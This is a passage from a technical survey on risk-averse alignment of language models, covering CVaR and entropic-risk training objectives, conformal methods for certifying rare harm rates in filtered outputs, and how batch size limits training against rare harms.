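| Before training | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| One model that takes α as input | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| A separate RA-RLHF model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| RA-RLHF at α = 0.1 only | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| RA-RLHF at α = 0.9 only | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |

The single model with adjustable α almost matches the separately trained ones, and training at α = 0.9 leaves a much worse tail. But the model trained only at α = 0.1 is within 0.1 of the best score at every level, including 0.8, so by this measure adjusting α added little. There is more reason to adjust it on the film review task, where at α = 0.8 the model trained at 0.1 scored 0.79 and the adjustable one scored 0.90, although the runs varied by more than that difference.

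Liu and colleagues also used a separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, to judge safety. At α = 0.2 on the harm task, the separately trained model won 56.4% of comparisons against the adjustable one. The best of the models trained at the five original levels won 41.5%. The differences were larger with this judge than with the cost model, in both directions.

For levels between those used in training, they prove that the extra error is at most proportional to the gap between neighbouring levels. The proof does not cover levels below the lowest trained level. They leave open how a developer should choose α, and recommend that high-stakes applications restrict users to a validated range.

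Their objective has another weakness, which follows from the exact solution of the RLHF objective. They apply CVaR to the reward after subtracting the KL term,

$$G(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Under the ordinary RLHF solution, $G$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every response to a prompt, so its CVaR (the average of its worst fraction) equals its mean at every α. No policy achieves a higher mean, and CVaR can never exceed the mean, so this solution is optimal at every risk level. A fully flexible model trained to the optimum would therefore be the same for every α. If changing α changes the real model, the cause must be the limits of the network or its training.

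Keeping the KL penalty outside the CVaR avoids this. For the best η, the policy that maximises $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(r)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ on a prompt is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\max(\eta-r(x,y),0)}{\alpha\beta}\Big).$$

Responses above the threshold keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy, while those below it become exponentially less likely as their shortfall grows. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, a shortfall of 0.5 makes a response about 148 times less likely relative to those above the threshold.

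### The worst responses to each prompt, or the worst overall

RA-RLHF's algorithm ranks completions of different prompts against one another, so it trains on the worst completions pooled across prompts. Liu and colleagues instead describe it as maximising the average of per-prompt CVaRs, which is what their own method does. The two objectives can rank two models differently on safety.

Suppose that model C's responses always have cost 10 on one prompt in ten and cost 0 on all other prompts. Model D's responses have cost 5 one time in ten on every prompt, and cost 0 otherwise.

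| Measure, with a tail of 10% | Model C | Model D | Safer by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled CVaR | 10 | 5 | D |
| Average of per-prompt CVaRs | 1 | 5 | C |
| Average cost on the worst tenth of prompts | 10 | 0.5 | D |

Averaging over prompts hides the prompts on which model C does badly, but it leaves model D's CVaR at 5 because model D's responses have the same tail on every prompt. The last row resembles Chaudhary and colleagues' evaluation, which barely detects model D's failures because it averages them with good responses to the same prompts.

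Neither ranking is right in every case. A developer who can recognise and block the prompts on which model C fails might reasonably prefer it to model D, which can fail on any prompt.

### How a rare catastrophe is diluted

CVaR averages over the whole tail, so it can hide a catastrophe in the same way as the mean, though to a lesser degree. An outcome in the tail with probability $p$ and cost $c$ contributes $pc/\alpha$ to the average. A harm of cost 1,000 that occurs once in 10,000 responses therefore adds only 1 to the average of the worst tenth:

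$$\frac{0.0001\times1000}{0.1}=1.$$

A mild improvement in most of the worst outputs can offset a rare, severe harm. Suppose every response in the worst tenth has a harm score of 5. Training lowers nearly all of these scores to 3.9, but one in 10,000 of all responses now scores 1,000. The average for the worst tenth falls from 5 to about 4.9, so the new model is safer by this objective.

The limit also appears in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019), where optimising CVaR protects against any reweighting of the data that makes each outcome at most 1/α times as common. Spectral weights can put more emphasis on the worst outcomes, but under any fixed, bounded weighting, a rarer harm still contributes proportionally less to the objective.

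α would have to be 0.0001 for the one-in-10,000 harm to fill the tail. Liu and colleagues trained at levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and the lowest level in Chaudhary and colleagues' comparison of settings is 0.2. Lower levels make training much noisier because fewer responses in each batch provide a training signal. Liu and colleagues' bound on the squared error of the threshold network's gradient grows as 1/α², so it is a million times larger at 0.0001 than at 0.1.

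### Entropic risk

Entropic risk gives large costs more influence without cutting off a tail. For costs it is

$$\rho_\lambda(C)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda C}\big],\qquad\lambda>0.$$

This comes from exponential utility, under which each additional unit of cost matters more than the last. As λ approaches zero the formula gives the mean, and as λ grows it approaches the largest possible cost. If a response costs 1,000 once in 10,000 times and otherwise nothing, the value depends strongly on λ:

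| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1 |
| Entropic risk, λ = 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Entropic risk, λ = 0.01 | 116 |
| Entropic risk, λ = 0.1 | 908 |

For large λ, a harm with severity $c$ and probability $p$ has an entropic risk of approximately $c-\log(1/p)/\lambda$. The probability affects this risk only through $\log(1/p)$, which is about 9.2 when $p$ is one in 10,000. When $\lambda c$ is well above 9.2, a harm this rare dominates the entropic risk, and small improvements elsewhere cannot offset it.

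*Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* (2025) presents an equivalent form of entropic risk, in which an adversary reweights the data to raise the expected loss but incurs a penalty of 1/λ times the KL divergence from the true distribution. CVaR lets the adversary reweight without penalty, but only up to a factor of 1/α. Entropic risk has no such limit, so a sufficiently extreme loss can lead to a very large reweighting.

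The drawback of entropic risk is its sensitivity to the cost scale. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that entropic risk, unlike CVaR, is not a coherent risk measure. Coherence requires, among other things, that doubling every cost doubles the risk. With λ = 0.01 and a harm rate of one in 10,000, doubling the cost of the harm from 500 to 1,000 raises the entropic risk from 1.5 to 116. Entropic risk therefore protects against catastrophes only if the cost model assigns them high enough costs. If costs are toxicity scores between 0 and 1, λ must exceed about 9 before a one-in-10,000 harm starts to dominate the risk.

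*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding policy gradient for language models. In its cost version, each response has a weight proportional to $e^{\lambda C}$. If one response in a batch of 100 has a cost of 1,000 and the rest have a cost of 0, then with λ = 0.01 that response gets 99.6% of the total weight. The method uses every response in the batch, but a batch without the rare harm still contains no direct information about it.

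### The same tools for harder problems

Jiang and colleagues used entropic risk with its sign reversed, so that training favours the highest rewards. Their aim was to help models discover rare correct solutions to mathematics problems, not to improve safety. Their method improved pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, without reducing accuracy on a single attempt.

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead concentrates training on problems the model still gets wrong, by giving extra weight to the worst 20% of scores, ordinary weight to the middle 60%, and none to the best 20%. Since each answer is either right or wrong, the method groups questions into bundles of five and uses the number of correct answers as the score. This reduces the flat-tail problem that affects yes-or-no judges. On two easier mathematics benchmarks, bundling raised the average from 65.8%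 to 68.3%.

On six harder benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 46.65% when trained with RiskPO. The model averaged 40.41% when trained with GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares several answers to the same question, and 43.87% with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. About 60% of RiskPO's lead over DAPO comes from three more correct answers across two 30-question competitions, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

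Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, weight prompts by how their pass rates compare with other prompts'. The weight is the density of prompts with similar pass rates, divided by the share of prompts with equal or lower pass rates. It therefore favours hard prompts, especially where many have similar difficulty. With a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, CurveRL averaged 53.4% pass@64 on five benchmarks, against 48.7% for the strongest alternative, with almost the same single-attempt accuracy (26.7% against 26.4%). Sun and colleagues argue that no weighting is best for every purpose, because the choice reflects an attitude to risk.

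Ren and colleagues call RiskPO's emphasis on hard problems risk-averse because the method focuses on the worst scores across bundles of questions. Sun and colleagues call the same emphasis in CurveRL risk-seeking because it gives more weight to prompts on which correct answers are rare. Both methods are meant to solve more problems.

Pass@64 requires only one correct answer in 64 attempts, but a safety requirement has to cover all 64 responses, because a single harmful one can be enough to cause damage. A model that responds safely 99% of the time is almost certain to give at least one safe response in 64 attempts, but there is only a 53% chance that all 64 will be safe.

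## Certifying tail risk after training

A model trained to avoid its worst outputs may still produce them, and its training loss does not show how often. Developers can measure this by running the finished model on held-out prompts, which played no part in training, and scoring the responses. The measured average is only an estimate, because a different sample would have given a different number. A certificate adds an allowance for this sampling error. When losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality provides a simple one, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

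$$\text{true mean}\ \le\ \text{measured mean}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A measured average of 0.02 over 1,000 responses gives an upper bound of 0.059 at 95% confidence. The bound adds 0.039 even when the measured average is zero, which makes it too loose for rare harms. Most of the methods below use sharper bounds, and several also adjust a filter until the bound is low enough.

### Setting a filter with conformal risk control

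*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a general method for choosing a threshold, which developers could apply to a safety filter. Suppose a classifier gives each response a harm score, and the filter replaces every response that scores at or above a threshold $t$ with a refusal, so a lower threshold is stricter.

The developer first collects a calibration set of $n$ prompts, each with a response that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The loss $L_i(t)$ is 1 if the response to prompt $i$ is harmful and passes the filter, and 0 otherwise. (Graded losses between 0 and 1 work too.) The next step is to compute a corrected average, which treats the coming response as if it had the worst possible loss:

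$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(t)+1\Big)\ \le\ \tau.$$

The filter uses the highest cutoff that satisfies this inequality, where $\tau$ is the target risk. Most of these papers write the target as α, which here stands for the tail fraction. If no cutoff satisfies the inequality, the filter refuses everything. With 999 calibration examples and a target of 0.01, the filter can let through up to nine harmful calibration responses, since (9 + 1)/1,000 = 0.01.

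The proof needs two assumptions. The calibration examples and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as when all are independent draws from one distribution. The losses must also be monotone, so that a stricter cutoff never increases any of them. An observer who could also see the new loss could pick the highest (least strict) cutoff at which all $n+1$ losses average at most $\tau$. The new example is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss at that cutoff is at most $\tau$. The developer can't see the new loss and assumes it is 1, which makes the cutoff at least as strict. By monotonicity, the expected loss is no higher.

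The correction also limits how low the target can be. Even if no harmful response passes the filter, the corrected average is $1/(n+1)$, so a filter that lets any response through cannot meet a target below that value. With 999 labelled examples the lowest achievable target is 0.001, and a target of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

A better formula would not remove this limit. Suppose the cutoff is just low enough to block every harmful response in the calibration set. A harmful response in the next example still gets through if it scores lower than all of those. Each of the $n+1$ examples is equally likely to contain the lowest-scoring harmful response, so the chance that the next response is harmful and gets through is almost exactly $1/(n+1)$ when harmful responses are common enough to appear in the sample.

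The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee is an average over the calibration data as well as the new response. A developer has only one calibration set, and in the example that lets nine responses through, about 46% of calibration sets would lead to a filter with a true risk above 0.01. For 95% confidence that the true risk is at most 0.01, the filter could let through only four. Results also varied in Angelopoulos and colleagues' own test on tumour images, where the target for the share of tumour pixels missed was 0.1. The measured share averaged 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.0114, so it must have exceeded the target in many of them.

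Monotonicity can fail in ordinary systems. A filter that refuses to answer after rejecting a response satisfies it, but one that draws a replacement may not, because a stricter cutoff can reject a harmless answer and accept a harmful one with a lower score. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without monotonicity the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that if the cutoff is chosen from a fixed list of $m$ values, the excess over the target is of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$. For 100 cutoffs and 999 examples this is about 0.07 before constants, far too large for a target of 0.001.

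### Bounding the whole distribution

Conformal risk control limits the mean loss, which can be low even when some losses are severe. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo et al., 2022) uses held-out losses to compute a curve that, with confidence $1-\delta$, lies at or above the true quantile function at every level. A weighted average of this curve then bounds the same weighted average of the true quantiles, so the curve simultaneously bounds the mean, VaR, CVaR and every spectral risk measure.

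The simplest such curve comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which shifts every quantile level by Hoeffding's allowance. With 1,000 responses and 95% confidence, the curve must be set to the largest possible loss for the top 3.9% of levels. If that largest loss is 1, the bound on the average of the worst 5% is 0.0387/0.05, or 0.77, even when all 1,000 observed losses are zero. The Berk-Jones statistic gives a tighter curve near the ends, and Snell and colleagues adapt it to CVaR. The approach still often overestimates risk, according to *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026).

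*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) uses these bounds to choose the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes each user's message. In the paper's example, an organisation has 25 candidate prompts and wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of responses have a toxicity score below 0.05. The method returns every candidate whose bound meets this requirement, and the organisation can then pick the most helpful one. Each additional candidate is another chance for an unlucky sample to make a bad prompt look good, which Snell and colleagues correct for by dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidates.

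### Calibrating a toxicity cutoff for the tail

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, apply tail bounds to a filter on a language model's responses. They treat human ratings as ground truth, but people can't rate every response in deployment, so the filter relies on a machine toxicity score. The method leaves the language model and the scorer unchanged and calibrates only the filter's cutoff.

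For each calibration prompt, the model writes a set of candidate responses, and people rate all of them. At a cutoff $t$, the filter accepts the candidates whose machine score is below $t$. Let $r_i(t)$ be the worst human rating among the accepted candidates for prompt $i$, or zero if there are none. A higher cutoff can only add candidates, so the loss $r_i(t)$ is nondecreasing in $t$ whatever the machine scores are.

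The next step is to sort these $n$ ratings and average the worst share α. This is an L-statistic, a weighted sum of sorted observations. Other weights give other spectral measures. The upper bound for CVaR is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha(t)+z_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\hat\sigma(t)}{\sqrt n},\qquad \hat\sigma(t)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{SD}\big(\max(r_i(t),q)\big),$$

where $q$ is the rating at the edge of the tail and $z_{1-\delta}$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 6,000 prompts, a tail of 10% and a standard deviation of 0.1, the allowance is 0.021. The method chooses the highest cutoff for which this bound, and the bound at every lower cutoff, is at most the target.

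Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 40 responses to each from Llama 2 7B. The "human" ratings came from Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier, rather than from people, and the machine scores came from copies of Detoxify retrained on biased data. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.57, 0.68 or 0.78, depending on the copy. The experiments therefore test the statistics under controlled disagreement between the two sets of scores, but they don't show how well the method handles real human judgement.

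The researchers calibrated on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, with targets from 0.15 to 0.35 for the average of the worst 50%, 25% or 10%. On the test prompts, the L-statistic version and the two versions based on DKW and Berk-Jones curves all kept the tail average at or below its target. The L-statistic version came closest to the target, so it needed the fewest attempts to find an acceptable response. The number of attempts fell as the machine scores agreed better with the "human" ones, but the bound holds even when they agree poorly.

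These targets concern common toxicity. Chen and colleagues chose them using a calculation in which removing the most toxic 10% of responses left a tail average of about 0.36, and removing 20% left about 0.14.

They describe their guarantees as finite-sample, but the theorem for the L-statistic holds only as the sample size approaches infinity. Like the t-test in the earlier example of model B, its bound can fail if the calibration set contains none of the rare, severe losses. The DKW and Berk-Jones versions are valid at any sample size, which is why their bounds are more conservative.

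Calibration also differs from the deployment the researchers recommend, in which the model keeps writing responses until one passes. Calibration used a limited set of candidates, screened for quality and variety, and counted a prompt as a harmless refusal if none passed. A system that keeps generating responses could eventually accept a toxic one for that prompt. To stay within the guarantee, it would have to build its candidates the same way and refuse when none passes.

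### Training through the calibration step

Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether conformal risk control could limit CVaR directly. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, show that it can, using the variational formula for CVaR. For any fixed $\eta$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\eta+\tfrac1\alpha\max(L-\eta,0)\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is a loss that rises whenever $L$ does. Conformal risk control can therefore limit its mean, which also limits the CVaR. The developer must choose $\eta$ on separate data because the proof treats $\eta$ as fixed before calibration.

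The floor is higher than for a mean. If losses run from 0 to 1 and every calibration loss is zero, the best choice is $\eta=0$, and the corrected average is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha(n+1)}.$$

With 999 examples and a tail of 5%, the lowest CVaR target that can be certified is 0.02. For yes-or-no harm, this is equivalent to the earlier floor of 0.001 on the harm rate, since a harm rate of 0.001 gives a CVaR of 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. With a tail of 0.1%, the floor is 1, the largest possible loss, so 999 examples are too few to certify any target below it.

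Yeh and colleagues bound the CVaR over the random draw of both the calibration set and the new example. An unlucky calibration set can therefore still produce a filter whose own CVaR over new examples exceeds the target, although they describe their bound as certain, in contrast to bounds that hold with high probability.

Their second contribution addresses the cost of calibrating only after training. A model trained without regard to the cutoff may need a very strict one, which for a safety filter would mean refusing many harmless requests. Conformal risk training splits each training batch in two. The first half sets the cutoff as if for deployment, and the second half measures performance at that cutoff. The gradient then has two parts, one for the model's direct effect on performance and one for its effect through the cutoff:

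$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial t}\,\frac{dt}{d\theta}.$$

When losses change only in jumps, the cutoff equals the score of one example, so $dt/d\theta$ is the gradient of that score. After training, the developer sets the final cutoff on fresh calibration data, and this step provides the guarantee.

Yeh and colleagues tested conformal risk training on tumour images and a simulated battery that trades electricity, not on language models. On the tumour images, calibrating an existing model to miss at most 1% of tumour pixels raised its false positive rate to as much as 80%. Conformal risk training kept the same limits on missed pixels and reduced false positives by 23% to 42% on average. In the battery simulation, it improved the average result by 7.2% to 22.6% while limiting the CVaR of financial losses, with tails of 10%, 5% and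 1%.

The method requires exchangeable data and monotone losses, although for CVaR some losses may rise with the cutoff while others fall. Its bound applies to a system with an adjustable cutoff, so extending it to language models would mean training a filter, either alone or together with the model.

### Testing a model and rejecting it if it fails

The high-confidence version of Safe RLHF by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues has no filter to adjust, and it returns no model if the trained one fails the held-out test of average cost. A model trained to meet the cost limit exactly would often fail this test, so training uses a stricter constraint that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. The multiple is larger than the one in the test because repeated checks against the same training prompts make a model look safer than it is.

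In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and δ set to 10%, the method never returned a model that exceeded the cost limit. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials did not show whether the test can reject an unsafe one. Zero failures in 30 independent trials would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, barely enough to support a claim of 10%. These trials resampled the same data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

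A second experiment used Llama-3.2-3B and held back 4,000 prompts for the test. Both the high-confidence method and ordinary Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 on average cost, but only the high-confidence method met −9 and −12. Each result comes from one run. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the high-confidence model's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46 times and more harmful 29 times, with 25 ties.

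The certificate covers the average of a learned cost. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model without the labels that Safe RLHF uses to set its zero point, so a certified average below zero doesn't correspond to any fixed level of harm.

They also offer a version of the test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which does not assume normality but requires bounded costs. This version would wrongly pass model B with probability at most δ. However, B's costs range up to 10,000, so with 1,000 responses the allowance would be 387, and the test would reject even a perfectly safe model.

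### Bounding one prompt at a time

All of these certificates pool different prompts, so they can hold even if one prompt usually gets a harmful answer. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) bound the output distribution for a single prompt. They sample many responses to it and count the harmful ones. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the harm rate at which a count that low or lower would have probability exactly δ. If none of 1,024 responses is harmful, the bound is 0.29% at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05).

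For graded scores, the DKW inequality bounds the share of responses above every harm level at once. With 1,024 responses, it adds 3.8 percentage points to the observed share, about 13 times the yes-or-no bound. A developer who cares about only one harm level should therefore choose that level in advance and count the responses above it.

One of their experiments used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it appeared to have forgotten them. With random sampling, the upper bound on the chance of a correct answer exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. The true chance could still be below 10% for those questions, but the sampled answers did contain the supposedly forgotten information. The researchers also tested three models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, drawing 1,024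 responses per request, and again found that choosing the most likely token understated the risk.

Proving that a model is dangerous requires a lower bound above zero, not just an upper bound. Ordinary sampling rarely gives such a bound for a well-aligned model because the sample usually contains no harmful responses. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) instead steers generation towards harmful responses to obtain a tighter lower bound that is still valid.

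Each of Scholten and colleagues' bounds applies only to its own prompt. Even slightly rewording the prompt creates a new output distribution, which needs a new sample. With 100 prompts and 95% confidence for each, up to five bounds could be wrong on average.

### What each certificate covers and what breaks it

| Method | What it bounds | Kind of guarantee | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Mean loss | Average over calibration sets | Pooled |
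| Quantile and Prompt Risk Control | Mean, VaR, CVaR or spectral measure | Confidence 1−δ | Pooled |
| Conformal Tail Risk Control | Tail average of the worst accepted rating for each prompt | Confidence 1−δ, in large samples for the main version | Pooled |
| Conformal Risk Training | CVaR | Includes the randomness of the calibration set | Pooled |
| High-confidence Safe RLHF | Mean learned cost | Confidence 1−δ, if the sample mean is roughly normal | Pooled |
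| Scholten and colleagues | Harm rate, or share of responses above a harm level | Confidence 1−δ | One prompt |

A pooled bound can greatly understate the risk for a small group of prompts. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) shows that a group's risk can be as high as the pooled target divided by the group's share of prompts. A pooled limit of 0.01 thus allows a risk of 0.5 on a topic that makes up 2% of prompts.

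Changes in the mix of prompts are even more dangerous. For losses between 0 and 1, the same paper shows that the new risk is at most the old limit plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the old and new distributions. If attackers start to send 1% of the prompts, this distance can be as much as 0.01, so a certified risk of 0.001 could rise to about 0.011 even though 99% of the traffic is unchanged. Developers can restore the guarantee by reweighting the calibration losses if they know how much more or less common each kind of prompt has become, but they rarely know this about new attacks.

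Changing the system around the model can have a similar effect. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a model answered only when its uncertainty was below a threshold calibrated to a target error risk of 0.10. Switching to a prompt template that asked for reasoning raised the risk to 0.203. Recalibration lowered it to 0.067, but the system then answered only 36% of the questions. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) finds that changing only the settings used to run a model can also invalidate a calibration. Zollo and colleagues warn that a company using an outside provider's model depends on the provider not to change it unannounced. Any later fine-tuning also requires a new certificate, because it creates a new model.

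Adaptive methods adjust the threshold as feedback arrives. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), a fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 tests with gradual drift, while an adaptive threshold missed it in only one. Both usually failed on entirely different datasets, where the unfiltered risk was at least four times the target. Adaptation is also poorly suited to rare harms, because a system that causes one serious harm in 10,000 responses gets almost no feedback to learn from.

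Repeated testing weakens a certificate. If a developer tests 20 unsafe models, each on fresh data with δ at 5%, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. The developer must divide δ among all the tests, including those of rejected candidates.

Finally, a bound computed from a judge's labels applies only to the harm rate the judge reports. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) separates this rate from the model's true failure rate and warns that confusing the two can lead developers to certify an unreliable model. Developers can also bound the judge's error rate, as *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) does, but the bound holds only for one distribution of prompts and the model that wrote the responses. The true harm rate is at most the judged harm rate plus the judge's error rate. If a developer knows only that the judge errs at most 1% of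 the time, this sum can't certify a harm rate below 1%, however many responses the judge labels.

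## How many samples tail objectives need

Even with a perfect judge, training against rare harms and measuring them both require many responses. The shortage of samples is worst in training, because each step uses only a small batch. If a fraction $p$ of responses is harmful, the chance that a batch of $n$ independent responses contains at least one harmful response is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a harm rate of one in 10,000 and a batch of 35, that chance is 0.35%.

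### What a batch contains

AOT learns from a fixed dataset, which in its main experiment had just over 60,000 preference pairs. If one rejected response in 10,000 contained some severe harm, a full pass over the data would include about six examples of it, and later passes would repeat the same examples.

Methods that train on the model's own responses have more samples to learn from. For risk-conditioned RLHF, Liu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of 8 prompts at every step for 10,000 steps, a total of 2.56 million responses. A model with a harm rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 256 harmful responses in that run, although more than 97% of the steps would contain none. Harmful responses also become rarer as training succeeds. At a rate of one in a million, the whole run would contain two or three.

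A small batch also limits how far into the tail an objective can reach. With α = 0.1, the tail of a batch of 35 is three or four responses. Once α times the batch size falls below one, the estimated tail average is the score of the worst response in the batch. For a batch of 35, this happens when α is below about 0.029, so lowering α from 0.01 to 0.0001 does not change the estimate.

Training on the worst of $n$ responses still optimises something definite. The expected cost of the worst response is

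$$\int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\,Q_C(u)\,du,$$

which is a spectral risk measure with power weights. For $n=35$, the worst 0.01% of responses gets 0.35% of the total weight. A developer who sets α to 0.0001 intends to give it all of the weight.

The batch formula for the CVaR gradient that Chaudhary and colleagues quote gives the policy no gradient when the tail contains only one response. The formula weights each tail response by its distance from the tail threshold, which it estimates from the same batch. A single tail response is itself the threshold, so its weight is zero. Chaudhary and colleagues' own method, RA-RLHF, avoids this problem because it does not subtract the threshold.

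### Batch size in the AOT experiments

Melnyk and colleagues trained AOT with several batch sizes and found that AlpacaEval scores rose with batch size. They used eight H100s, and memory limited them to 35 examples per GPU. They expected the improvement because a larger batch gives a better estimate of the two distributions, and they cite their bound on the dominance violation in support.

The experiment is weaker evidence for that explanation than it seems. The $n$ in the bound is the number of training examples, which stayed the same as the batch size varied. Larger batches also reduce gradient noise in any method, and the experiment did not vary the batch size for DPO, which does no sorting.

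The eight GPUs together process 280 examples per step, but the published code sorts each GPU's examples separately. Averaging the eight gradients reduces noise, but each sorted list still has only 35 entries. Accumulating gradients over several small batches, a common way to save memory, has the same limitation.

### Bias from small batches

Averaging over many steps reduces the noise in a batch estimate of the hinge penalty, but not its bias. Suppose preferred and rejected scores are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The two distributions are identical, so dominance holds and the true penalty is zero. With one preferred and one rejected score per batch, the rejected score is higher a quarter of the time, so the average penalty is 0.25. The average falls to about 0.05 with 35 of each and about 0.005 with 3,500.

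On average, the AOT penalty computed on small batches is at least as large as the penalty on the full distributions. This is because combining the matchings from all possible batches gives a valid matching of the full distributions, and its penalty cannot be lower than that of the best matching. Part of AOT's gradient therefore comes from violations that exist only in the batch.

For CVaR the bias is in the opposite direction, and small batches make the tail look milder than it is. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst tenth averages 0.95. The worst response in a batch of ten averages only 0.909, and the worst ten in a batch of 100 average 0.946. Taking the worst tenth of every batch selects a tenth of all responses, but it misses some of the worst ones when a batch contains more than its share of them.

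Melnyk and colleagues prove that the bias in AOT's gradient disappears as the batch grows, assuming that the scores are bounded and have a smooth distribution, and that the slope of the penalty changes gradually. The proof compares each score's partner in the batch with the partner it would have if the full distributions were known. The error depends on how much two sorted lists differ when both come from the same distribution. Melnyk and colleagues do not say how quickly this error shrinks. For bell-shaped scores, such lists differ most at their ends, the part that matters for rare harms.

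### Getting more from each batch

The simplest remedy is to pool scores across GPUs before sorting them. RAD can work with only two responses per prompt because its constraint applies to costs pooled over prompts. Chittepu and colleagues gather the costs from all GPUs before computing the quantiles. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on two GPUs, so pooling doubled the number of costs in the sorted list. None of their experiments isolates the effect of pooling. Pooling requires little communication because the GPUs exchange only one number per response. AOT could use it too, since hard sorting needs only the scores to decide which responses to match.

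A training run can also keep scores from recent batches to estimate the tail threshold. With 10,000 stored scores, a 0.1% tail contains ten responses. But the stored scores are out of date because they come from earlier versions of the policy, and they improve only the threshold estimate. The gradient still needs tail responses in the current batch. AOT, RAD and risk-conditioned RLHF do not store scores in this way.

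The threshold network in risk-conditioned RLHF has a similar purpose, since it learns η over many batches. Given η, each response's contribution to the gradient depends only on that response, so the gradient estimate is unbiased at any batch size. However, η may be wrong, in which case training raises a lower bound on CVaR, because the true CVaR is the maximum of the variational formula over η.

For $B$ prompts with $N$ responses each, Liu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the policy gradient is at most

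$$K^2\left(\frac{1}{BN}+\frac1B\right),$$

where $K$ depends on the size of the rewards and grows as 1/α for the lowest risk level in training. With their settings of $B=8$ and $N=32$, the bracket is 0.129, and 0.125 of that comes from the small number of prompts. Even unlimited responses per prompt would lower the bound by only 3%. One response to each of 256 prompts would use the same number of responses and make the bound more than 16 times lower.

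Their bound for the threshold network's gradient grows as 1/α², which is pessimistic. The proof allows any probability of a response falling below the threshold, so it uses the largest variance a yes-or-no event can have, 1/4. If the threshold is accurate, that probability is α and the variance is about α, so the squared error from sampling responses grows as 1/α. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.0001 then makes this error about a thousand times larger, while the 1/α² bound grows by a factor of a million.

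Liu and colleagues tested the learned threshold on Pythia models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the Pythia experiments, they also used it to train a separate model for each risk level, and in most cases these models beat RA-RLHF at the same level. This result favours a learned threshold over selecting the worst responses in each batch. But the two methods also differ in whether they rank responses within a prompt or across prompts, and the lowest risk level in these tests was 0.1.

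Oversampling hard prompts directly addresses the shortage of examples. If dangerous prompts make up one in 10,000 and training draws them 100 times as often, about 30% of batches of 35 will contain one. Each must then count for a hundredth as much in the gradient, or training will optimise for a different mix of prompts. Greenberg and colleagues used this technique in simulators. Chaudhary and colleagues stress that every batch needs enough worst cases, but they adapted that work's gradual lowering of α rather than its oversampling, and they draw prompts from a fixed dataset. The closest language-model experiments are RiskPO and CurveRL, which give hard mathematics problems more weight without drawing them more often.

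Oversampling prompts does not help when every prompt has the same small risk of a harmful response. Training would then need to sample harmful responses more often, which is the aim of importance sampling.

### How many clean responses show that a harm is rare

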